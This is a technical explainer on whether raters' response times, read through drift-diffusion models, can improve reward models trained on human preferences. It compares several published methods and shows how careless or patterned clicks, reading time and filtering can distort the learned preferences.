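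Raters re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. A trial counted if the rater returned to the request or a response after moving to another section, spending at least a second there. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials, the rejected one in 25% and the request in 26%. Raters also skipped more words in the rejected response than in the chosen one (22 compared with 16), mostly towards the end, which suggests they often decided against a response before finishing it.

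Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but raters who went back and forth between the two responses agreed less often. Many of those who re-read may have been checking a choice they had nearly made, since 74% of them returned to their chosen response last. Going back and forth looks more like indecision. Both behaviours lengthen response time, so we need the reading path to tell them apart.

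Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, spending 338 milliseconds per word on the responses, compared with 315 for those who agreed. For two responses of average length, the difference is about six seconds in a minute and a half of reading. Difficult text, slow readers and close preferences could all contribute to this difference. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. When two raters out of three agree, each of them belongs to one agreeing pair and one disagreeing pair, so the same reading times appear in both groups.

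The share of words that raters uncovered had no clear relation to agreement. It averaged 58% among those who agreed and 57% among those who disagreed, so reading less does not necessarily make a label worse. But this comparison excludes the 1.9% of trials in which raters uncovered fewer than 10% of the words, which are the trials most likely to be careless clicks.

Reading records are most useful when combined with repeated pairs. Blurring hides the words of a response but not its length, so a rater can choose by length without uncovering any text.

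| | Picks the same response after a swap | Picks the other response after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Read much of the text | A preference, or a rule about the wording, such as choosing the more confident response | A weak preference, a difficult pair or no preference |
| Read almost nothing | A rule about appearance, such as length | A random click, or always clicking one side |

At 315 milliseconds per word, a rater could uncover about 19 words in 6 seconds. If those words include a condescending first line and the rater rejects the same response again a week later, a strong preference is a good explanation.

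Uncovering words with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, so times from such an interface aren't directly comparable with times from an ordinary one. Some people in a pilot study complained about the slowness. A developer could use this method for a small sample and record only scrolling and clicks for the rest.

### Estimating several causes in one model

A hierarchical diffusion model can combine these records. It estimates separate parameters for each rater but assumes that raters resemble one another to some extent. For rater $j$ and pair $i$, one version would be

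$$v_{ij} = s_j d_i, \qquad \log a_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j m_{ij}, \qquad \tau_{ij} = \gamma_j + \rho_j w_i.$$

The drift $v_{ij}$ is the difference in quality between the two responses, $d_i$, multiplied by how clearly the rater tells responses apart, $s_j$. The barrier $a_{ij}$ changes with $m_{ij}$, the number of labels since the rater's last break. The non-decision time $\tau_{ij}$ grows with the number of words $w_i$ at a rate $\rho_j$, the rater's reading time per word. To fix the scale, we could set both the noise and the average of $s_j$ to 1.

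The hierarchical part of the model assumes that each rater's parameters come from a distribution for the whole group. Suppose raters average 0.25 seconds per word, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one rater's first ten labels alone give an estimate of 0.40, with a standard error of 0.10. The model would estimate about 0.28 for this rater, because ten labels are weak evidence of such an unusual speed. If 160 labels alone still gave 0.40, the standard error would be about 0.025 and the model's estimate would rise to 0.37.

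*HDDM* (Wiecki, Sofer and Frank, 2013) provides software for models like this. In its main example, the barrier varies from trial to trial with a measure of brain activity, but a developer could use text length or time since a break instead. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019) describes software that fits a diffusion model to people's answers to a set of items. That setup is closer to raters labelling a shared set of pairs.

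Both models need to allow for stray answers. *Motor speed does not impact the drift rate* assumes that 5% of response times are outliers, spread evenly over the possible range. This could account for some delays from phone calls and some accidental clicks, and a two-state guessing model could handle frequent careless clicking.

The model can't separate causes that always occur together. For example, if the longest pairs all come at the end of a session, we can't distinguish the effects of length and fatigue, however many labels we collect. We still have to randomize the order of the pairs and schedule the breaks.

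### How many labels a diffusion model needs

In simulations of 12 people who each made between 20 and 150 choices, Wiecki and colleagues found that the hierarchical method, which shares information between people, recovered the true parameters more accurately than three methods that treated each person separately. The advantage was greatest when there were few choices per person. But sharing information doesn't remove the need for enough data. In *How sleeping minds decide*, healthy participants gave only three to five answers per condition while asleep, too few for the researchers to check whether their model recovered the right parameters.

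*Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* reports that earlier diffusion-model experiments used anywhere from fewer than 100 to several thousand trials per person. At 50 seconds per label, 150 labels would take a rater about two hours, and 1,200 would take almost 17 hours. Laboratory experiments also tend to repeat a few conditions many times, whereas every pair of chatbot responses has its own difference in quality. Several raters would therefore have to label each pair, because otherwise it would be hard to separate an unusual pair from an unusual rater with the model.

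Besides the number of labels, it matters how often people make errors, which here means choosing the response they would usually reject. Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, simulated people with known parameters and found that their error rate affected how well a diffusion model recovered those parameters. The table shows correlations between the true and estimated values.

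| Errors | Drift, 150 trials | Barrier, 150 trials | Drift divided by barrier, 150 trials | Drift, 1,200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 15% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

When people almost never make errors, raising the drift and the barrier in proportion hardly changes the model's predictions. Fitting the model then gives a very good estimate of the ratio of drift to barrier, but not of either one separately. This is a problem for preference learning because errors are rare when preferences are strong, and the ratio alone is not enough to compare raters.

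Lüken and colleagues recommend an error rate of 15 to 35% when there are few trials and at least 5% when there are many. A developer would therefore need to include plenty of close pairs. They also cite earlier work by Ratcliff, who could estimate high drift rates because people made enough errors on harder items, as long as the barrier was the same for easy and harder items. Raters who become more careful when a pair looks difficult would violate that condition.

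Varying people's caution helped more than varying the difficulty. A developer could ask raters to work quickly in some blocks and carefully in others, but it may be wrong to assume that the instruction changes only the barrier. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) reviews an experiment in which asking people to be more careful also raised their estimated non-decision time, and another in which it affected the drift as well. Both could easily change in labeling, because raters in a hurry would probably read less of each response.

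Dutilh and colleagues gave 17 teams of experts the same 14 datasets, each from a controlled experiment with two conditions, and asked them to work out what the experimenters had changed between the conditions. The teams used different models and methods but reached broadly similar conclusions, and many of the simpler methods did as well as the complex ones. A developer with data from a similar experiment could start with a simple diffusion model and add the effects of text length and breaks once the design makes it possible to estimate them.

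## Does response time help to train reward models?

A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so response times could improve it even if no single time is very informative. Four methods published between 2024 and 2026 use response times along with choices. All four did better than using choices alone in simulations, and one also did better on people's real choices about money. But when researchers tried one of the four on real comparisons of chatbot responses, response times were no more useful than random numbers.

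### Dividing the average choice by the average time

The first method uses the ratio of drift to barrier, which equals the average choice (+1 for one option, −1 for the other) divided by the average decision time. Suppose a person compares each of three snacks with the same reference snack ten times.

| Snack | Times chosen over the reference | Average choice | Average decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
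| Crisps | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 seconds | 0.5 |
| Nuts | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1.0 seconds | 1.0 |
| Chocolate | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.5 seconds | 2.0 |

The choices alone don't show whether this person likes chocolate more than nuts, but the ratios suggest that the preference for chocolate is twice as strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as its sweetness and price. An ordinary linear regression of the ratios on the features estimates the weights. The ratio is enough to rank one person's options because that person's barrier is the same for all of them.

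The method needs repeated answers to the same question. With a single answer, the ratio is 1 divided by the decision time, with a plus or minus sign, and very short times make it far too large on average. This exaggerates every preference, and weak ones by the largest proportion. If the barrier is 1, single-answer ratios average 0.36 for a drift of 0.2, 1.7 for a drift of 1, and 4.0 for a drift of 3.

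The researchers designed the method for a system that chooses its own questions and has limited time with a person to find their favourite option. After each round of questions, the system estimates the person's preferences and drops the options that look worst. Quick answers help this system because they leave time for more questions. In the drift-diffusion model, if we record decision times, each second of decision time provides the same amount of information about the drift whether the preference is weak or strong. If we record only the choices and the barrier is 1, each second spent on pairs with a drift of 3 provides about 3% as much information.

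The researchers tested the system on three datasets of human choices. In one, 42 people chose between gambles that each offered an equal chance of two foods. In another, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a reference snack, ten times each. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's answers, then used it to simulate that person's answers to the system's questions. In all three datasets, the system picked the wrong favourite less often when it used decision times as well as choices.

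The gain was about the same when the system used whole response times without subtracting the non-decision time, but this may not hold for labeling. Non-decision time averaged 0.75 seconds in the food gambles, where the fitted models imply that an indifferent person would typically have needed about two seconds to decide. For a rater who reads for 45 seconds and then decides in five, non-decision time makes up most of the response time. The simulations also gave each person a constant non-decision time, whereas reading time changes from one pair of texts to the next. The researchers warn that response times may be less reliable in crowdsourcing, where people's focus varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers.

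### Protecting the reward model from errors in predicted times

Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so a developer can't average the times for each pair. Sawarni and colleagues instead train a model to predict the average decision time from the pair's features, which lets them use information from similar pairs. The predictions will sometimes be wrong, and a simple method would pass these errors on to the reward model. For example, if the predicted time is 20% too long, the estimated preference will be 17% too weak.

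Their method limits this damage in three steps.

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the choices. This gives a rough preference strength $\hat r$ for every pair.
2. Train a second model to predict the average decision time $\hat t$ for every pair.
3. Train the final reward model, whose score gap for the pair is $r$, to minimise the average of

$$\big(Y - \hat r\,(T - \hat t) - r\,\hat t\big)^2,$$

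where $Y$ is the choice (+1 or −1), $T$ is the actual decision time, and the barrier is 1.

Without the middle term, this would be the simple method. The middle term compares the actual times with the predicted ones. If the predictions are too long on average for some kind of pair, the term uses the rough preference strength to correct for the difference.

The correction is not perfect, because the rough preference strength is also wrong. But the remaining error in $r$ is the product of the errors in $\hat t$ and $\hat r$, divided by $\hat t$. When both errors are small, their product is much smaller, and if either is zero, the final estimate is right. Statisticians call a method with this property orthogonal. The table shows the results with unlimited data when the true drift is 1 and the true average decision time is 0.76.

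| Predicted time | Rough preference strength | Estimate from the simple method | Estimate from the orthogonal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Sawarni and colleagues also argue that mistakes about the non-decision time do very little harm to the final estimate. That seems too optimistic. Suppose the developer fails to subtract 0.24 units of reading time from every response. The recorded times will average 1.0 instead of 0.76, and the second model will learn to predict 1.0. Because the predictions match the recorded times, the middle term corrects nothing, and the estimated preference falls from 1 to 0.76. A drift of 3 would fall to 1.7, because the extra 0.24 is large compared with the short decision times of strong preferences. The method protects against bad predictions of the recorded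 times, but not against recorded times that measure something other than decision time.

In their main analysis, Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone has the same reward function and that the developer knows the barrier. They prove that for linear reward functions, the estimation error grows exponentially with preference strength when the method uses only choices, but much more slowly when it also uses response times.

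They also ran a simulation with an unknown barrier. A randomly generated neural network provided the true rewards, and a drift-diffusion model produced choices and times for 2,000 pairs. The table shows the trained reward models' squared error, which measures how far off their estimated rewards were, and their regret, which measures the reward lost by picking the worse of two options.

| | Choices alone | Simple method | Orthogonal method |
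|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, barrier of 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Squared error, barrier of 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Regret, barrier of 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Regret, barrier of 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Response times helped more when the barrier was high, since cautious people nearly always choose the better option and their choices therefore give little information about how strongly they prefer it. At the higher barrier, the orthogonal method halved the squared error but reduced regret by only 18%. Its regret was barely lower than the simple method's, which suggests that the correction mattered more for estimating the strength of preferences than for picking the right option.

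The researchers also used Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of preferences between AI-generated images, and the orthogonal method again had the lowest error and regret. They simulated the raters by scoring the images with an existing model and using a drift-diffusion process to turn the differences in score into choices and response times. The experiment shows that the method can handle complicated inputs such as images if people behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

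### Averaging raters who disagree

People often want different things from a chatbot, and pooling their choices can hide how strongly each group feels. Suppose 80% of raters slightly prefer response A, with a drift of 0.5, and the other 20% strongly prefer response B, with a drift of 3 towards it. If the barrier is 1, 59% of the labels will favour A, and a Bradley–Terry model will score A higher. But the average preference is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B.

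Echenique and colleagues propose a weighted average of choices that can reveal this even when the labels are anonymous. Their method gives fast answers more weight than slow ones, and the raters who prefer B in this example answer almost three times as fast.

The ratio of choice to time would weight each single answer by 1 divided by its time, which exaggerates preferences. Echenique and colleagues derive the one smooth weighting that is right on average for every drift. For a barrier of 1, their formula gives these weights:

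| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

A choice of B after 0.2 time units therefore cancels out about 25 choices of A, each made after one time unit. Because a few fast answers have so much weight, the average is noisy. In the example, a developer would need about 1,100 labels on that one pair to have an 80% chance of detecting that B is better on average. When pairs share features, the method can pool information across them with a linear regression, so it needs fewer labels per pair.

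The method treats a drift of 3 in one person as six times as important as a drift of 0.5 in another, which makes sense only if people's drifts are on the same scale. Echenique and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, using response times to compare people's utilities. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, rules out any satisfactory way of combining people's rankings without such comparisons. But a pharmacist may have a high drift because errors about medicines are easy for them to see, and the method would count this as caring more.

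Assuming that raters share a barrier can also distort the average. Suppose a hasty rater has a barrier of 0.5 and a careful rater has one of 1, and both have a drift of 1. Weights for a barrier of 1 would make the hasty rater's preference count as about 3.1 on average, while weights for a barrier of 0.5 would make the careful rater's count as only about 0.12. Underweighting careful raters is the more likely error in a mixed group, because with 5,000 labels an answer after 0.1 time units has billions of times as much influence on the estimated barrier as an answer after one time unit. If hasty raters tended to prefer shorter responses, the estimated average would lean heavily towards short responses.

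Echenique and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters with a shared barrier. As the number of labels grew, their method's error kept falling, while the error from using choices alone eventually stopped shrinking. The results were only moderately worse when the barrier had to be estimated than when it was known.

They then used real choices and response times from 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one between a day and a year later. They calculated the target, the average preference across people, by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the results. They removed the names, drew random samples from the 13,793 choices, and tried to recover the target from each sample.

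Each estimate consists of two numbers, one for how much people care about money and one for how much they mind waiting. Since the overall scale was unknown, the researchers compared only the direction of the estimate with that of the target. With 5,000 choices, their method's estimates had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Their method therefore reduced the error from about 6.5 degrees to about 3.6.

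This is better evidence than a simulation because the response times came from real people, who probably differed in caution. But estimates from choices alone were already close to the target. The direction also depends only on the trade-off between money and delay, while a reward model for chatbot responses has to learn far more.

### Ranking the times instead of measuring them

The three methods so far use formulas from the drift-diffusion model. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, faster answers tend to come from stronger preferences. A group might contain one rater's answers about texts of similar length. The method never compares times from different groups.

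Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to produce score gaps in the same order. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate this with four comparisons. The last column shows score gaps that a reward model might learn.

| Preferred option | Rejected option | Response time | Possible score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_1$ | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 |
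| $a_2$ | $b_2$ | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 |
| $b_3$ | $a_3$ | 1.7 seconds | 0.9 |
| $b_4$ | $a_4$ | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 |
| Anchor | | | 0 |

The anchor is an imaginary comparison with a fixed gap of 0. It ranks below every real comparison, so the reward model has to score each preferred option above the rejected one.

Training uses the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It builds the ranking from the top, picking each item with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score gap. The five values are $e^{1.7} = 5.47$, $e^{1.0} = 2.72$, $e^{0.9} = 2.46$, $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ and $e^0 = 1$, so the probability of the whole ranking is

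$$\frac{5.47}{13.30} \times \frac{2.72}{7.83} \times \frac{2.46}{5.11} \times \frac{1.65}{2.65} = 0.043.$$

A reward model that gave all four comparisons a gap of 1 would also prefer the right option every time, but the probability of this ranking would be only 0.021. Training raises this probability, so it pushes the model towards larger gaps for faster choices. If a group has only one comparison, the calculation reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer can mix timed and untimed labels.

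The second and third comparisons in the example have the same response time, so their order is arbitrary. In practice, the method splits tied comparisons into separate rankings.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on simulated data with only 50 training comparisons. They divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the response times in each group by a random factor, to imitate raters who work at different speeds. The table shows how often the trained model predicted the better option when a drift-diffusion model had produced the choices and times. It also shows the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the utility differences.

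| Training method | Better option predicted | Correlation with true size |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 76.3% | 0.50 |
| ResponseRank | 77.7% | 0.56 |
| ResponseRank without separate groups | 69.9% | 0.33 |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 67.2% | 0.23 |

The gain was small because decision times in this model are so noisy. In another simulation, with more reliable times, ResponseRank raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.8%. But the bottom two rows show that comparing times across raters with different speeds, or using times with no information in them, was worse than ignoring times.

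### A direct test on chatbot responses

Kaufmann and colleagues then applied ResponseRank to MultiPref, the public dataset of chatbot comparisons that includes labeling times. MultiPref has 227 raters and four labels for each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. To imitate a typical dataset, they used one randomly chosen label per pair and ignored ties. They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as a reward model 30 times, each time with a different random division of the data.

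Each version of the training ranked the comparisons differently. One used response time, comparing times only within the same rater and among texts of similar length, and ranked at most two comparisons together to limit the effect of noise. Another ranked comparisons randomly, a third used the raters' own statements about whether their preference was slight or clear, and a fourth used agreement among the four raters.

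The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that uses material from outside MultiPref and covers areas such as maths, safety and keeping to the user's request.

| Information used in training | RewardBench 2 score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 52.6 | ±1.0 |
| Choices and response times | 47.2 | ±2.0 |
| Choices and random rankings | 47.7 | ±1.7 |
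| Choices and stated strength | 53.2 | ±1.2 |
| Choices and agreement | 55.6 | ±0.9 |

Adding response times lowered the score by more than five points. Random rankings lowered it by about the same amount, so the times seem to have contained almost no usable information about preference strength, and they were probably not biased in any particular direction. The reward model got worse because it was trained to fit a nearly random order.

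On pairs held out from MultiPref itself, response times raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.4%, but random rankings raised it almost as much, to 72.2%. Training on the choices alone for two passes through the data instead of three raised it to 74.2%. The rankings probably helped by keeping the model from fitting the training labels too closely, which doesn't require any information about preference strength.

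Stated strength did slightly better than choices alone on RewardBench 2, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement gave a clear gain of three points, and the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the final score of choices alone. This shows that ResponseRank can use information about strength when it is good enough. But when the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, the method did worse than choices alone unless they limited the rankings to two comparisons.

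The agreement version used four labels per pair and the choices-alone version used only one, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the three extra labels would have been more useful on new pairs. The size of the gain also depends on how a developer uses the extra labels. Training a Bradley–Terry model to predict the level of agreement, instead of a plain choice, improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

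### Why the times contained so little information

Kaufmann and colleagues looked at how response times in MultiPref correlated with agreement, which they treated as a stand-in for the true preference strength.

| Correlation | Value |
|---|---|
| Time and text length, within raters | +0.47 |
| Time and agreement, all labels together | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement, within raters | −0.08 |
| Time and agreement, within raters and for texts of similar length | −0.05 |

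As expected, raters took longer over long texts and were slightly faster on pairs where people agreed. But the correlation with agreement, −0.08, is tiny. If both quantities had bell-shaped distributions, the faster of two answers by the same rater would have the higher agreement about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Comparing times within raters strengthened the correlation a little, but comparing only texts of similar length weakened it again. Longer texts had slightly lower agreement, so part of the little information in the times was about length, which a developer can measure by counting words. The researchers also tried rankings with no grouping, grouping by rater alone, and grouping by rater with 2 to 32 categories of length, but the choice had very little effect on the RewardBench 2 score.

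They say the correlation was weak because the clock kept running while raters answered the follow-up questions and justified their choices. A rater with a strong preference might even spend longer on the justification because they have more to say.

We can check whether this explanation is plausible with the earlier example, in which the decision accounts for only 2% of the variance in the recorded time. Suppose the correlation between decision time and preference strength is −0.5, and neither reading nor the follow-up questions depend on strength. The recorded time would then have these correlations with strength:

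| What the recorded time includes | Correlation with preference strength |
|---|---|
| Reading, choosing and follow-up questions | −0.07 |
| Reading and choosing | −0.14 |
| Choosing, with all but 2 seconds of the variation in reading time removed | −0.42 |

The first row is close to what Kaufmann and colleagues found, so a fairly strong relation between decision time and preference strength could be hidden in MultiPref. But the inputs are invented, and a dataset in which decision time had no relation to strength could look much the same. The example also suggests that differences in reading time would still hide most of the relation if the clock stopped at the first click.

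Agreement may also be the wrong measure, because a rater who quickly and strongly prefers the less popular response would weaken the correlation even though the response time correctly reflected that rater's preference. A more direct test would compare each rater's response times with that rater's own "slight" and "clear" grades. Separating the graduates from the ordinary crowdworkers would also help, since someone who knows the subject may decide faster for reasons unrelated to preference strength.

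### From brief choices to long texts

The results are easier to reconcile when we look at where the times came from.

| Method | Source of the times | Result compared with choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice divided by average time | Models fitted to people's food choices | Fewer mistakes about a person's favourite |
| Orthogonal method | Simulation, including simulated choices between real images | Lower error and regret |
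| Weighted average | Simulation | Error keeps falling as labels increase |
| Weighted average | Real choices between payments | Slightly closer to the average preference |
| ResponseRank | Simulation | Slightly to clearly better |
| ResponseRank | Real comparisons of chatbot responses | Worse, about the same as random rankings |

Most of the successes come from simulated data, in which a computer generated each response time from the size of the utility difference. Several of these experiments used the same drift-diffusion model to generate the data and to derive the formula for analysing it. They show that the methods can recover preference strength when response times reflect it, but they don't show whether real raters' response times do.

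The payment experiment and the brief choices that Konovalov and Krajbich analysed suggest that response time reflects preference strength when real people make simple choices. Someone choosing between two payments can take in the whole question at a glance, so most of the variation in response time can come from the decision. In MultiPref, by contrast, raters had to read two long texts and then answer further questions.

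The orthogonal method and the weighted average need decision times, so to use them on data like MultiPref, a developer would first have to subtract the time for reading and follow-up questions from the time recorded for each label. ResponseRank needs only the order of the times, but it can't recover the correct order if reading time has changed it. The MultiPref result is therefore a reason for caution about the other methods too, although Kaufmann and colleagues tested only their own.

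Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying again on datasets where raters only make a plain choice. Before training any reward model, a developer could check whether this is worthwhile by testing for a correlation between preference strength and the time to the first click. If the true correlation is −0.14, as in the example, about 400 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it is −0.07, the developer would need about 1,600 comparisons for the same chance.

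## How can misread response times mislead a reward model?

Training on MultiPref's response times did about as much harm as training on random rankings. Response times can do even more harm when careless answers follow a pattern, because a method that treats fast answers as strong preferences may give those answers more influence than careful ones. Carelessness also does some harm unrelated to timing, so we begin with careless labels that have no response times.

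### Random clicks without timing

Suppose attentive raters prefer response A to response B 95% of the time, and 20% of all labels are random clicks. A then wins 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of the labels, and a Bradley–Terry model learns a score gap of 1.82 instead of 2.94. The table below shows the same calculation for other gaps.

| True score gap | Gap learned with 20% random clicks |
|---|---|
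| 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 2.20 |

Large gaps shrink most, because a response that every attentive rater prefers still wins only 90% of the labels. The gaps stay in the same order, so the reward model would still tend to score the better response higher.

The sizes of the gaps matter when a chatbot has to weigh risks. In the earlier medicine example, the dose the chatbot would state is right 95% of the time. If a correct dose is worth only 0.2 more than a referral to a pharmacist and a wrong dose is worth 10 less, the chatbot should refer the user. With the shrunken gaps, the reward model would score the dangerous option, stating the dose, higher than a referral by an average of 0.95 × 0.16 − 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.04.

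Experiments on label noise mostly test whether reward models rank responses correctly, and by that standard the models are fairly robust. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2, with preferences graded on a seven-step scale that had a tie in the middle. They replaced some grades with random ones, or moved some one step up or down at random. The table shows the average score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score about 0.5.

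| Share of grades changed | Random grades | Grades moved one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Making a quarter of the grades random lowered the score by only four points, but it reversed only about 11% of the labels, because a random grade is in the wrong direction three times in seven. Moving grades by one step made no clear difference. These shifts went up and down equally often, so the errors could cancel out, although Afsharrad and colleagues call the shifts systematic. Raters who all exaggerate would be a harder test.

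Large datasets also help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from those noiseless raters would have given, and results still followed the same trend with scale. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more data before the trend becomes clear. The simulated labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, which mostly produces errors on close pairs, where an error matters least.

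Noise does more harm in other kinds of training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines training in which a program checks a model's answers, for example to maths problems, against stored ones. Accuracy fell measurably when 20 to 30% of the stored answers were wrong, and the researchers found no safe level of noise. Unlike a random click on a preference pair, a wrong stored answer can reward the same mistake every time the problem comes up.

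### What timing does to the errors

Suppose the developer also uses response times, and the preference is weak, with a barrier of 1 and a drift of 0.2. Attentive raters choose the better option 60% of the time and take 0.99 time units on average. We can replace 30% of their answers with contaminated ones and calculate what different methods would estimate from unlimited data.

The table compares three of them. The first converts choice frequencies into a drift, the second divides the average choice by the average time, and the third is the weighted average that Echenique and colleagues propose. All three use the correct barrier. If the unit of time is ten seconds, the fast answers take half a second and the slow ones take 100 seconds.

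| The contaminated 30% | Choices alone | Choice divided by time | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random clicks at time 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Clicks at 0.05, always for the better option | 0.47 | 0.62 | 5.8 |
| Clicks at 0.05, always for the worse option | −0.16 | −0.23 | −5.6 |
| Random answers at time 10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Careful answers, with a break, at time 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

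Fast random clicks hardly affect the ratio of average choice to average time, because they lower both by nearly the same proportion. The average choice falls from 0.197 to 0.7 × 0.197 = 0.138, and the average time falls from 0.987 to 0.7 × 0.987 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.706, so the ratio is still about 0.20. Timing helps even more when the preference is strong. At a drift of 3, the same clicks would reduce the estimate from choices alone to 0.86, but the ratio would still be 2.8.

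The ratio is much less accurate when fast clicks follow a rule. If the slightly better option is also longer, and careless raters always click the longer one, the average choice rises to 0.438 and the ratio to 0.62. A weak preference then seems three times as strong as it is. If the worse option is longer, the estimate favours the wrong response. Across a dataset, a reward model would learn to reward length heavily, because the raters who judge by length are also the fastest.

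Slow answers cause the opposite error, making a preference look weaker than it is. Random answers at time 10 raise the average time to 3.69 and reduce the ratio to 0.04. A break has nearly the same effect, even if the rater returns and chooses carefully. With 30% random answers at time 10, a strong preference with a drift of 3 would have a ratio of 0.22, about the same as that of an uncontaminated weak preference.

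The weighted average gives almost no weight to slow answers. An answer at time 0.05 gets a weight of about 19, compared with 0.16 at time 1, so one careless click at time 0.05 counts as much as about 120 choices made at time 1. Random clicks cancel out on average, but they make the estimate so noisy that a developer would need more than 30 times as many labels for the same precision. If the clicks follow a rule, they don't cancel out, and they dominate the estimate.

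If the developer had to estimate the barrier from 5,000 labels, with 30% of answers at time 0.05, the procedure of Echenique and colleagues would give about 0.53 instead of 1. With that estimate, the weighted average would fall to about 0.02 if the clicks were random. If the clicks always favoured the better option, it would be about 2.6, still 13 times the true value.

Ranking answers by speed keeps extreme response times from getting extreme weights, but it still ranks careless clicks highest. In the earlier mixture example, where 10% of labels were quick guesses and all engaged answers were slow, about 97% of the fastest tenth of labels would be guesses. ResponseRank would treat these as the strongest preferences in the dataset.

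A careless click would also affect a reward model more under ResponseRank than under ordinary training. Suppose a click for the worse response, with a true gap of −1, is ranked above three genuine choices with gaps of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. A reward model with the correct gaps gives the click a 27% probability under the Bradley–Terry formula, but only a 4.5% probability of ranking first. ResponseRank would therefore have to change the model more to fit the click.

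Kaufmann and colleagues found in simulations that using response times can make predictions worse when the method treats a rater's habitual speed as a sign of preference strength. They tested a method that assumes a fixed formula linking response time to preference strength, and they generated the times with the same formula. When all raters worked at the same speed, the method predicted the better option 81.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for choices alone. When groups of raters worked at different speeds, its accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 76.9% for choices alone.

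### Whose answers does a time filter remove?

A developer who knows about these problems might delete the fastest answers, or give less weight to the slowest. Some experiments support cleaning up preference data in general. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models learned faster and generalised better from pairs it classed as robust than from ambiguous ones. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports simulations in which reward models trained on more ambiguous comparisons lost more reward, and suggests that developers may need to filter such comparisons out.

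But hard comparisons also look like noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, have noisy labels. It also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. Filtering out disputed labels would therefore remove many of the hard cases, where a reward model may most need guidance.

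Discarding slow labels can remove the best-informed ones. Suppose 100 raters compare two long technical responses, one of which has a serious error near the end. Forty raters stop early and choose the faulty response after 200 seconds. The other 60 find the error and choose the sound response after 300 seconds. A 250-second limit would remove all 60 informed labels and leave only the 40 that favour the faulty response. Keeping every label but weighting it by 1 divided by its response time would turn the 60% majority for the sound response into a tie.

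Deleting fast answers can disproportionately remove answers from people with strong preferences. In an earlier example, 80% of raters slightly preferred A, with a drift of 0.5, and 20% strongly preferred B, with a drift of 3. If the developer deletes every answer with a decision time below a third of a unit, the first group loses about 18% of its answers and the second loses about 61%.

| | All answers | Fast answers deleted |
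|---|---|---|
| Share of labels from raters who strongly prefer B | 20% | 11% |
| Share of labels for A | 59% | 65% |
| Bradley–Terry gap in favour of A | 0.35 | 0.63 |

No one in this example was careless. The raters' average preference favours B, so deleting the fast answers pushes the gap further in the wrong direction.

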